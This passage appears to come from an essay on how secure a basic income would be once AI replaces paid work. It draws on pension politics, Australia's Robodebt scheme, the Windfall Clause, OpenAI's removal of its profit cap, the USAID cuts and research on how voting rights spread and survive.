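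Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, supports each step with survey data. People aged 65 and over had more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for those aged 35 to 49. In a 1981 survey, 81 per cent followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults. About half belonged to AARP. In 1996 they were 7 per cent more likely to vote than people aged 35 to 64, and 27 per cent more likely than people under 35. Twelve per cent had given money to a campaign, compared with 9 per cent of people aged 35 to 64 and 3 per cent of those under 35.

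Her most encouraging result for supporters of UBI is that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to write to officials to complain about Social Security. Richer Americans usually take more part in politics, but the poorest two-fifths of older people got over 80 per cent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18 per cent. Depending on the government seems to have made poorer pensioners bolder, which is the opposite of what critics of basic income fear.

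The evidence for this is thin, though. It comes from 235 older people, and even the group most likely to write had an estimated chance below 6 per cent of having written in the past five years. Older Americans also became healthier and better educated as Social Security grew, which probably explains some of their rising activity.

It is also hard to prove that this activity protected the benefits. Campbell describes surges of letters to Congress against Reagan's 1981 proposals and later against George W. Bush's plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts. Both plans failed, but both also had powerful opponents in Congress. Campbell wrote in 2003 that no single study had yet shown conclusively that differences in participation change policy.

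### How governments cut pensions anyway

Thatcher's most effective cut was a change to the formula for raising Britain's basic pension. Until 1980 the pension rose each year with prices or earnings, whichever had risen faster. Her government tied it to prices alone. According to Pierson, by 1988 a married pensioner received £65.90 a week instead of the £79.90 due under the old formula, and the government was saving £4 billion a year.

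Pensioners could still buy as much as before, so they had no obvious moment to protest, and Britain had no equivalent of AARP to explain what they were losing. Thatcher said in 1986 that if you hold public spending "against a background of growth you have got what you want". The government's actuary calculated that if real earnings grew by 2 per cent a year, the pension would replace about half as much of a person's earnings after forty years as it had in 1980. Britain did not restore the link to earnings until 2011.

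Thatcher's government also tried to abolish an additional pension, the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme, which was only about ten years old and had few recipients to defend it. Employers and insurers did much to stop the plan. Workers' contributions paid for current pensions, so abolition would have made workers and employers keep funding existing pensioners while also saving for the workers' own retirement. The government kept the scheme but made it much less generous, which cut its projected cost for 2021 from £16.4 billion to £7.1 billion.

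A UBI would lack the protection that past contributions give a pension scheme. A government that abolished a pension scheme would still have to deal with the promises made to people who had paid in, but it could abolish a UBI, stop paying at once and owe nobody anything.

In the United States, the successful cuts came in 1983, when Social Security's reserves were about to run out. A bipartisan commission shared the blame. Congress delayed an inflation increase by six months, taxed some of the benefits of better-off recipients and raised the retirement age to 67 in small steps starting in 2000. Pierson cites a projection that, for people retiring at 65, benefits would fall between 1985 and 2030 from 63.8 to 51 per cent of previous earnings for a low earner and from 40.9 to 35.8 per cent for an average earner. Many of those who lost most were still decades from retirement.

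Greek pensioners lost more, and much faster. In 2009 a new government revised the budget deficit from 3.7 to 13.6 per cent of GDP, according to Angelaki's *Pension And Health Care Reforms In Post-Crisis Greece* (2018). Greece soon needed loans from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded savings. By 2018, after repeated cuts, a total loss of 40 per cent was "not uncommon" among pensioners, according to in.gr's *Hundreds of retirees protest pension cuts, will lose 3-4 monthly cheques* (2018). The average loss was probably smaller, since total pension spending fell by only about 9 per cent between 2010 and 2014.

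Another round of cuts was due in January 2019 and would have cost some pensioners up to €350 a month, according to Protothema's *Greek pensioners face losses of up to €350 per month* (2018). The government cancelled it shortly before it was due to take effect, when its finances had improved and an election was less than a year away. Greek pensioners could vote throughout, but this seems to have protected them only once the government could afford to drop the cuts. The Greek case is therefore better evidence about payers who lack the money than about those who have become unwilling to pay.

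### Social Security's next test

American pensioners may soon face a larger benefit cut than any Reagan achieved. In 2025 Social Security took in $1,449 billion, $160 billion less than it spent, and drew the difference from reserves of about $2.6 trillion. The Social Security Trustees expect the retirement fund's reserves to run out in 2032, after which its income would cover only 78 per cent of the benefits it owes.

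Social Security also has a separate disability fund, which is in better condition. If Congress let the two funds share money, they could pay full benefits until 2034 and 83 per cent of benefits after that, falling to 65 per cent by 2100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026).

Pierson lists inaction among the welfare state's main protections, because a benefit usually continues unless politicians agree to change it. Here, though, inaction would cut the retirement benefit by 22 per cent. If policy feedback is as strong as he and Campbell think, we should expect Congress to find the money before the cut takes effect. The trustees put the funding gap over the next 75 years at about 1.5 per cent of GDP, which the country could afford.

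In 2025 Congress gave taxpayers over 65 a temporary extra tax deduction. Santens would expect this sort of favour, but the deduction also worsened Social Security's finances by reducing its revenue from income tax on benefits. Politicians who fear older voters may therefore still neglect the fund that pays those voters' benefits.

Labour-replacing AI would make the problem much worse, because most of Social Security's money comes from taxes on wages. Congress could pay for benefits from other taxes, but in the 1970s it rejected President Carter's proposal to do so. Conservatives wanted the system to rely on payroll taxes so that limited revenue would restrain spending. Relying on payroll taxes lets workers feel they have paid for their pensions, but it also creates funding crises, when governments find it easiest to cut pensions.

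### Recipients with less standing

Poor families have fared worse than pensioners. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American cash benefit for poor parents, did not rise automatically with prices, and many states let inflation reduce its value. Recipients were also less politically active than their incomes and education would predict. Campbell argues that this was partly because caseworkers asked intrusive questions and seemed free to decide who got paid, which taught recipients that they had little influence over the government.

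In January 1996 Pierson observed that programmes for the poor had generally been no easier to cut than universal ones, partly because cutting them saved so little. That August President Clinton signed a law that abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children and ended families' legal entitlement to cash assistance. The replacement programme gave states a fixed sum that did not rise with inflation, required many parents to work, and limited most families to five years of federally funded cash assistance.

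The law's supporters argued that most of these parents could get jobs. That argument would not hold if machines did nearly all the work, so recipients of a basic income might not be accused of laziness. But governments sometimes keep a condition after its original purpose disappears, and they can justify new conditions on other grounds, such as good behaviour.

*The UBI dystopia*, a LessWrong post by an Australian resident, draws its main evidence from Australia's treatment of benefit claimants. Its best-known example is Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded money back from people who had claimed benefits. The scheme calculated debts as if people had earned their yearly income evenly throughout the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings. The scheme would average that income over the year's 26 fortnights,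 count it as A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and bill the person for a debt they didn't owe.

People who received these demands had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from casual jobs they had held years earlier. Private debt collectors pursued some of them. The method was unlawful, and the government eventually settled a class action that the LessWrong writer values at about US$1.2 billion.

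The post also covers income management, in which a government controls how recipients spend their benefits. Australia issued some recipients with a cashless debit card that they could not use to withdraw cash, gamble or buy alcohol. In the first trial areas, the card was compulsory for people on most working-age benefits but optional for old-age pensioners, which suggests that the government trusted pensioners much more.

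Some Australian claimants must also look for work under the supervision of private job agencies, whose staff can suspend their payments without a hearing. The LessWrong writer fears that a UBI would keep these practices, because governments would probably build it from existing welfare systems. The writer also doubts that it would stay universal, since few politicians would want to defend paying sex offenders, draft-dodgers or people accused of terrorism.

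Several readers replied that these abuses come from conditions, which a real UBI would not have. This answers Robodebt well, because officials would have no need to check earnings if the payment did not depend on income. It answers exclusion less well, because a government would still have to decide who counts as a member of society, as Kuwait's did. The writer also spent an hour searching for people who had lost benefits for extremist politics and found none. At least in democracies, officials seem more inclined to punish claimants for breaking rules than for their political views.

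Disabled people who have never worked are a closer match for future UBI recipients, because they have neither earnings nor a record of contributions. The United States supports many of them through Supplemental Security Income, whose payments rise with prices each year. Congress has thus kept paying people with very little leverage, which is consistent with Trammell and Ho's argument. But the programme also limits savings, and from 1989 until at least 2025 a single person with more than $2,000 in countable assets could not receive it. Prices more than doubled over that time and Congress left the limit unchanged, so the rule became much stricter without any new vote.

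### What a basic income would keep and lose

A UBI would keep the pension's broad coverage, so much of what Campbell found would still apply. Everyone would receive it, so nobody would have to convince a caseworker that they qualify. Recipients without jobs would have time for politics and a strong reason to follow it. They would also make up most of the electorate, whereas pensioners are a minority everywhere.

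But a larger group is not always better organised. Pensioners share an age, an association and interests that younger people don't have. Recipients of a universal basic income would be a much less distinct group and would disagree about most things besides the payment. They would have no natural equivalent of AARP, though one might develop once a government threatened a cut.

The cost would also fall on different people. Pierson's argument depends on recipients having more at stake than taxpayers. Social Security cost about $8,700 in 2025 for each worker who paid into it. If the 10,000 owners imagined in *The benevolence of the butcher* funded the same system, each would pay about $161 million a year. They would have a strong reason to organise against it, and such a small group could do so easily. Recipients would be defending their livelihoods, but millions of them would have to coordinate.

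Most pensioners believe they have earned their benefits. Campbell quotes Franklin Roosevelt, who said that contributions gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to them. The first generation to live on a UBI could make a similar claim, having worked and paid taxes before AI took over their jobs. Their grandchildren could not, but they might claim a share of an inheritance, as Alaskans do with their oil. Mongolia's decision to keep paying children shows that voters sometimes protect people who have contributed nothing.

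Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old. A 30-year-old who votes to cut the pension is cutting her own future income. An owner of robots would not expect to need a UBI one day, unless fortunes rose and fell so quickly that even the rich wanted insurance.

Pensions also help pensioners' families, because a worker whose mother loses her pension may have to support her. This gives pensioners allies who can still strike and whose taxes the government needs. If nobody in a family had a job, a cut to the UBI would hurt all of them, and none would have the economic bargaining power to defend the others. Pensioners' security today may depend partly on their children's work being needed, and no country has yet tested how well pensions would survive if it weren't.

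One reader of *The UBI dystopia* suggested starting with the pension and gradually lowering the eligibility age. New recipients would then join a popular programme with powerful defenders rather than a new programme without them. This would make the most sense while many people still had jobs, because each age group could see its turn coming and would have paid in for at least part of its life.

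## Payments from companies and from foreign governments

Pensioners can vote against a government that cuts their income, but people who live on payments from a company, or from a state where they are not citizens, have no vote over the payer. If they also have no work to withhold, they would need someone else to make the payer keep its promise.

### Who can hold a company to a promise

Announcing a plan to share profits does not necessarily give anyone a legal right to them. A contract creates such a right, but normally only for the parties to it, so the public would depend on whoever signed on its behalf to enforce it. Charity law offers more protection, because once assets belong to a charity, its directors must use them for its stated purpose, and a state official can take them to court if they don't. Regulators can also block a deal or attach conditions to it. Reputational pressure doesn't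 require a court, but it comes from customers, staff and investors, who may not care much about the recipients.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract for sharing the profits of AI. Companies would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity, and they would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount rises in brackets, like an income tax, but the brackets depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy:

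| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion a year.

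Even a donation that large, shared equally among 10 billion people, would give each person only $49 a year. Under the same brackets, each person would get about $485 a year if the company earned 10 per cent of world output, and about $5,800 if it earned half. O'Keefe and colleagues had more targeted uses in mind, such as retraining, although they also describe the clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance".

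The amount also depends on how many companies share the profits. One company earning 10 per cent of world output would owe about $4.8 trillion. Ten companies earning 1 per cent each would together owe about $240 billion, a twentieth as much, because none would reach the 20 per cent bracket.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but their clause has the advantages of needing the agreement of individual companies rather than a political majority and of being able to send money across borders. It is also cheap to sign. They estimate that a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the profits in the example, and then owing $488 billion a year for ever, would face an expected cost of about $649 million in today's money, using a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash. They argue that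 American courts should allow the pledge because courts judge such decisions by what directors could expect at the time.

The low expected cost of signing is also the clause's main weakness. A company that signed at an expected cost of $649 million would owe $488 billion every year if it succeeded. This is a standard commitment problem, and nobody would know whether the company would pay until the money was due.

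*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* presents a 2020 objection by Leike, an AI safety researcher, that a company earning $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause, while the people drafting it today might have $10 million. Under the brackets above, that company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that, but it could still vastly outspend the drafters. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since a trillion dollars cannot change the evidence or the judge. Leike's example of the American tobacco settlement also suggests that it matters who sues. The states won $206 billion, but their legal fees exceeded $8 billion, which few charities could have risked.

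Even a clause without loopholes might be hard to enforce. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, argues that an English court might dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" and award little for its loss. The court would not order a company to carry out a promise for which it had received nothing in return. A company close to a breakthrough could also sell its technology to a good-faith buyer who had never signed the clause, and the court would not undo the sale.

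Breaking the contract could then be cheaper than keeping it. If the company in the example refused to pay, spent $5 billion on lawyers and had a 30 per cent chance of being ordered to pay in full, its expected cost would be about $151 billion instead of $488 billion. Even with a 90 per cent chance of losing, it would be better off on average unless the damage to its reputation cancelled out the saving. The law student suggests giving the company something in return for its promise and letting a panel of experts assess the damages, but finds no foolproof solution.

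### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's promise had stronger legal backing because a charity controlled the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created a business under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI (2019) announced a cap for its first investors of 100 times their investment and expected lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

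OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. Through the cap, it therefore promised the public most of the gains in a future where AI did most of the work. OpenAI did not promise anyone an income, and it warned in the announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI's cap on investors' profits may have weakened before it was removed. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, an online forum post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and be 38 times as high after twenty, so investors could eventually have kept almost all the profits even with the cap in place.

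In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. After months of talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) said in May that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the company would remove its caps on profits. Sam Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He described the change as a move to a simpler structure, not a sale.

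OpenAI also said it needed the change to raise money. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure did not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a restructuring. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, disagreed that capping returns at 100 times the investment really limited OpenAI's ability to raise funds. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the restructuring, adds that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors would have had little reason to fight them unless they thought that was possible.

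Investors had economic bargaining power because they could withhold billions of dollars that OpenAI needed. The public stood to gain from the cap but had nothing to withhold, so it depended on officials to bargain for it.

### What the nonprofit received

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the business, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. All shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

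Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table assumes, for illustration, that investors and employees could have claimed up to $1 trillion under the old caps. It leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's own capped stake and any new shares that would dilute the 26 per cent.

| Total value of the business | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's 26 per cent |
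|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing yet | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the new terms, the foundation gets money sooner, and it gets more if OpenAI is merely a very successful company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, makes both points in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) and says that the stake grows as the company succeeds. But the foundation gets much less if OpenAI captures a large part of the economy, which is when most people might need the money. Using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions, Obsolete estimates that OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion in that case. Most of that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps, whereas a 26 per cent stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

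The OpenAI Foundation has not promised to pay anyone an income. Its first commitment is $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year. It had received the new stake only two months before the end of the year, so its 2025 grants are a poor guide to later years. Its directors choose what to fund, and people who would prefer cash to medical research have no way to demand it.

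### What the attorneys general secured

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to assess the recapitalization. In a December 2024 letter, California's justice department told OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose (The Markup, 2025).

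Both attorneys general eventually agreed not to object, in return for conditions. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. None of the published conditions restores the cap or requires payments to the public.

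OpenAI and the attorney general can end the California agreement by written consent, so a future attorney general could release the company from it without asking the beneficiaries. The nonprofit's directors may also give up the special shares that carry control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that these shares are separate from the 26 per cent stake. The nonprofit could therefore give up either its stake or its control and keep the other.

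California's attorney general speaks for humanity in dealing with OpenAI but also answers to the state's voters. The state's agreement with OpenAI lists jobs, economic growth and tax revenue in California among its considerations, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. People in Kenya or Bangladesh also belong to "all of humanity", but they cannot vote for the attorney general, and the agreement contains no comparable promise to them.

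Critics are divided over how much the officials achieved. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The boards of the nonprofit and the business were almost identical at first. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed a second director of its own, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two such directors on a board of eleven. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, was more positive because he thought the directors' legal duty to the mission gave the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene.

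Elon Musk, who donated to OpenAI in its early years, tried to enforce the original promise. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued after the three-year time limit, and the judge dismissed the claims. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk said he would appeal.

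One of the world's richest donors therefore lost before a court ruled on the main question. A member of the public would have had less money and a weaker claim to be heard. The pressure for returns may also grow, since OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 to sell shares to the public (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026).

### How the United States dismantled USAID

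Foreign governments have more money than any charity, but they can stop paying much faster. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had run most American civilian aid since 1961. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained.

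Most of this aid paid for medicine, food and services rather than a basic income, but its recipients also had little bargaining power. They could not vote in American elections, and few Americans depended on their work. USAID spent less than 1 per cent of the federal budget, but this low cost did not protect the aid. Owners might leave a small payment alone because attacking it would put their own wealth at risk, whereas the American government risked very little by ending aid.

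Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet*) compared death rates in countries that had received more and less USAID money. They projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts lasted, including about 4.5 million among children under five. In March 2025, Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, had estimated that American aid was saving about 3.3 million lives a year. Both figures come from models, not counts of deaths, and the projection depends on how much of the gap other governments fill.

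In March 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order for the government to pay nearly $2 billion to organisations that had sued over USAID contracts and grants, for work they had already done. In September the Court let the administration withhold $4 billion that Congress had approved but the government had not yet spent, finding that the law on withheld spending probably did not allow these groups to sue. Patients had no claim even to the first kind of payment, because they had not earned money under a contract or grant.

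In July 2025, at the president's request, Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved. Senators first removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV. PEPFAR had long had supporters in both parties and among American churches, so some recipients abroad did have defenders who could vote in American elections.

Aid continued on a smaller scale and with new conditions. In early 2026 Congress approved about $50 billion for diplomacy and aid, roughly a sixth less than the year before, and did not restore USAID. The State Department had begun negotiating health agreements that require individual governments to spend more of their own money. Kenya signed the first in December 2025, for up to $1.6 billion over five years.

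### People in countries without large AI companies

If a few countries collect most of the income from AI, their governments could pay a national UBI and leave everyone else out. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states would find it hard to extend such payments to non-citizens, and they foresee something like a "global caste system based on country of birth". They also expect migration to become harder, because rich countries admit migrants largely for the economic value of their work. People excluded from the payments could then be unable to move to a country that offers them.

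Non-citizens living in a rich country would be only slightly better placed than those abroad. The government could include long-term residents in its UBI, but it could also exclude them, and they could not vote against it for doing so. Even citizenship is not always secure, since Kuwait has revoked it from some of its citizens.

A poorer country could try to tax what foreign AI companies sell there. That would give it revenue of its own, but the companies' home governments may retaliate. Even Canada, a rich country, dropped a tax on large technology companies' local revenue in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that relied on foreign AI to run its hospitals and power stations would find it even harder to resist such pressure.

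Company pledges and foreign aid have some advantages for people who have lost their economic bargaining power. A company or foundation can start paying without waiting for a new law, and it can send money across borders, which O'Keefe and colleagues rightly note few taxes do. Having several payers also reduces the risk that all payments stop. If three payers each have a 2 per cent chance of stopping every year and decide independently, the chance that at least one is still paying after fifty years is about 74 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a single payer.

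Payers often cut payments at the same time. In February 2025, while the United States was cancelling its aid programmes, Britain announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Governments under similar pressures make similar decisions, and AI companies would probably also cut payments together if a recession or an expensive race for computing power strained their budgets.

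Competition between payers helps recipients only if they compete for something the recipients have. Rival governments have long used aid to win military bases, minerals and diplomatic support, and some poor countries could still offer these after AI replaced labour. AI companies, however, compete mainly for investors, staff and computing power. When OpenAI explained why it was dropping its cap on investor returns, it pointed to rivals that had no such cap, so competition gave it a reason to promise the public less.

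## Whether the right to vote would protect the income

People who live on a basic income from their own government can vote for or against the government that pays them, while people who depend on company pledges or foreign aid have no vote over who pays them. If AI did nearly all paid work, basic income recipients would also be most of the electorate. Suppose that 90 of every 100 voters live on the income and the other 10 own enough capital not to need it. A party that wants to cut the income needs 51 votes, so even with the support of every owner, it must persuade 41 of the 90 recipients to vote for a smaller income.

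One view is that recipients do not need economic bargaining power because they can elect a government that taxes the owners. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that rulers have to consider the wishes of voters, but with everyone else "it is in their option whether they will do so or not". He added that even honest rulers are usually too busy to think much about people they can safely ignore.

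If this reply is right, votes would keep a future government paying, and premise 4 of the argument against relying on a basic income is false. But the reply holds only if recipients keep the vote, democracy survives when the state no longer needs its people, and elections still decide what the government does.

### Whether recipients would keep the vote

Mill wanted to deny the vote to anyone who had received parish relief, the public money that English parishes paid to the poor, in the previous five years. He argued that a man who cannot support himself by his work "has no claim to the privilege of helping himself to the money of others". He also thought that people who pay no tax have every reason to vote for lavish spending.

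Britain already had a milder version of this rule. The Reform Act of 1832 barred people from voting in towns if they had received parish relief in the previous year, and Parliament extended the bar to the counties in 1867. It made an exception for medical relief in 1885 and abolished the rule in 1918, when it gave the vote to almost all men and many women. In the United States, about a dozen states excluded paupers at some point, according to Alexander Keyssar's *The Right to Vote* (2000), and some of those exclusions were still law in the 1930s.

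Some people still make the argument behind these rules. An essay from Liberty Fund (2015), an American foundation that promotes classical liberal ideas, restates Mill's rule in terms of modern "welfare dependency".

If a government applied the old rule to a UBI, it would disqualify the whole electorate, because owners would receive the income too. To exclude only some recipients, the government would need a different test, such as whether a person pays more in tax than they receive. Mill came close to this test when he complained that a person on relief brings to the common stock "nothing, or less than he takes away".

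But Mill's defence of the exclusion would fail in an economy without jobs. He called it acceptable because it was temporary, and because everyone could, or ought to be able to, meet the condition if they chose. He opposed permanently excluding any class and wrote that a civilised nation should have "no pariahs". If machines did nearly all the work, people on a basic income could not regain the vote by finding jobs, and their exclusion would be permanent.

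Parliament also let some people who lived on public money keep the vote before it extended the same protection to others. The Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 created Britain's first pension funded from general taxation, and it stated that no one would lose the vote for receiving the pension. People on poor relief did not get the same protection until 1918. A UBI resembles the pension more than it resembles poor relief, because people would receive it as a right, without having to prove that they were destitute.

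In his Quillette essay, Shapira expected people who still had jobs to demand more than higher pay. He argued that they would also need "a privileged political status" to keep working while others did not. The danger to everyone else's vote is greatest during the transition, because full automation would leave few workers to demand this status. If 30 of every 100 voters still did essential work, they could threaten to strike, but the other 70 would have no work to withhold. The last workers could therefore take the vote from everyone else before the country reached full automation.

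Governments have taken the vote from large groups that already had it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after it adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests. Mill had recommended a literacy test, but he warned against letting an official decide who should have the vote. Registrars in the American South had that discretion and used it to exclude black citizens. Landowners in Louisiana still depended on black workers, but this did not protect the workers' votes once the federal government had stopped enforcing their rights.

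A majority can also shrink the electorate in stages. In theory, 51 of 100 voters could exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could exclude the other 25, and two more rounds would leave only eight people with the vote. At each step, a majority of those who could still vote would support the exclusion.

Optimists can reply that people who see the second vote coming will oppose the first, and that a party that threatens to disenfranchise people gives them a strong reason to vote for its opponents. This is probably true of an open attack on all recipients, but it is less convincing for groups that most voters already see as outsiders, such as recent immigrants or people with criminal records.

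### Whether democracy depends on people being needed

Some critics think elections exist only because rulers once needed ordinary people or feared them. If so, elections should become less secure for everyone when machines replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

Past rulers' fear of revolt is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, counted revolutions in other countries instead. These revolutions warned rulers and encouraged their opponents. After revolution broke out in France in 1848, for example, Belgium and the Netherlands extended the vote that year, and Denmark did so in 1849.

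Aidt and Jensen studied 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938 and found that one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It was also associated with 75 per cent higher odds of a major suffrage reform that year. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year were 3 per cent, 75 per cent higher odds would mean a chance of about 5 per cent.

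The effect was larger in countries closer to the revolution. It was smaller where incomes were more unequal, perhaps because the rich there had more to lose from giving poor people the vote. Aidt and Jensen also tested the influence of ideas by counting each country's prominent liberal thinkers and politicians, at home and in exile, and found no significant effect. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also prompted reform in Africa and led to Britain's 1832 Reform Act.

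These results support Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites give up power to prevent a revolt, but do not rule out other explanations. Aidt and Jensen acknowledge that foreign revolutions may have helped mainly by giving reformers within the elite a better argument against their colleagues. A count of famous liberals is also a crude measure of how far liberal ideas had spread.

Von Knebel (2026) reviews the research in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratization. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, but this is weak evidence because strikes and mass protests can threaten a government even when few people own guns. He puts more weight on falling inequality, the need for large armies and the need for educated workers. The last two would disappear if AI replaced soldiers and workers,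 so his account is no more reassuring than Aidt and Jensen's.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the argument about armies with data from around the world since 1817. They considered two ways in which conscription might have led to the vote:

- Governments may have offered men the vote in return for fighting, in which case reforms should come during wars.
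- Governments may have feared armed men coming home, in which case reforms should come just after wars.

They found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only during wars, which fits the idea of a bargain. They found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms. The data included only 47 extensions of the vote in 1,371 country-years, so a few cases could strongly affect the result.

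*Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009), a study of suffrage around the world, concluded that poorer classes got the vote because of revolutionary threats, while women got it because of electoral calculations. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) found that 44 per cent of the countries that gave women the vote did so gradually, after some men already had it. Politicians in those countries supported the reform if they faced real competition and expected women to vote for their party.

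Women's suffrage is encouraging for people on a basic income, because it suggests that competition between parties can extend rights to people who do not threaten a revolt. But the same competition can lead a party to exclude its rivals' voters, as happened in Louisiana. Women also did a lot of work that their countries needed, so we cannot infer from their history how parties would treat people whose work had no economic value.

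Even if fear and military need created the vote, they may not be necessary to keep it. Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Belgium all extended the vote between 1917 and 1919, and none appears in Aidt and Jensen's list of countries that had reversed such reforms by 1938. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away afterwards. Ingesson and colleagues also found no evidence that conscription protects democracies from coups.

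Italy and Germany also extended the vote in 1919, but both were dictatorships by 1933. Their rulers still needed millions of workers and soldiers, so a government's need for its people is not enough to save a democracy. The critics claim that this need is necessary, which is much harder to test because every democracy so far has depended on its people for work, taxes or defence. Some countries have stopped depending on their people for one of these, but no democracy has yet done so for all three.

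Once people have the vote, other forces may keep democracy going. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, finds that none of the 69 democracies that collapsed into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007 had an income per head above $10,000. He suggests that rich people in rich countries mind taxes less because an extra dollar matters less to them. He also argues that elections help democracies survive new economic problems, because politicians who fear losing office respond before the problems can bring down the system.

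Boix thinks this makes a full democratic crisis unlikely in advanced countries, even though he expects AI to increase inequality. His evidence is the best there is for optimism, but it comes from countries that depended on their citizens' work, as even Norway does. The rich oil monarchies had never been democracies, so they could not appear among the democratic collapses he studied. His data also stop in 2007. Von Knebel cites research showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a breakdown.

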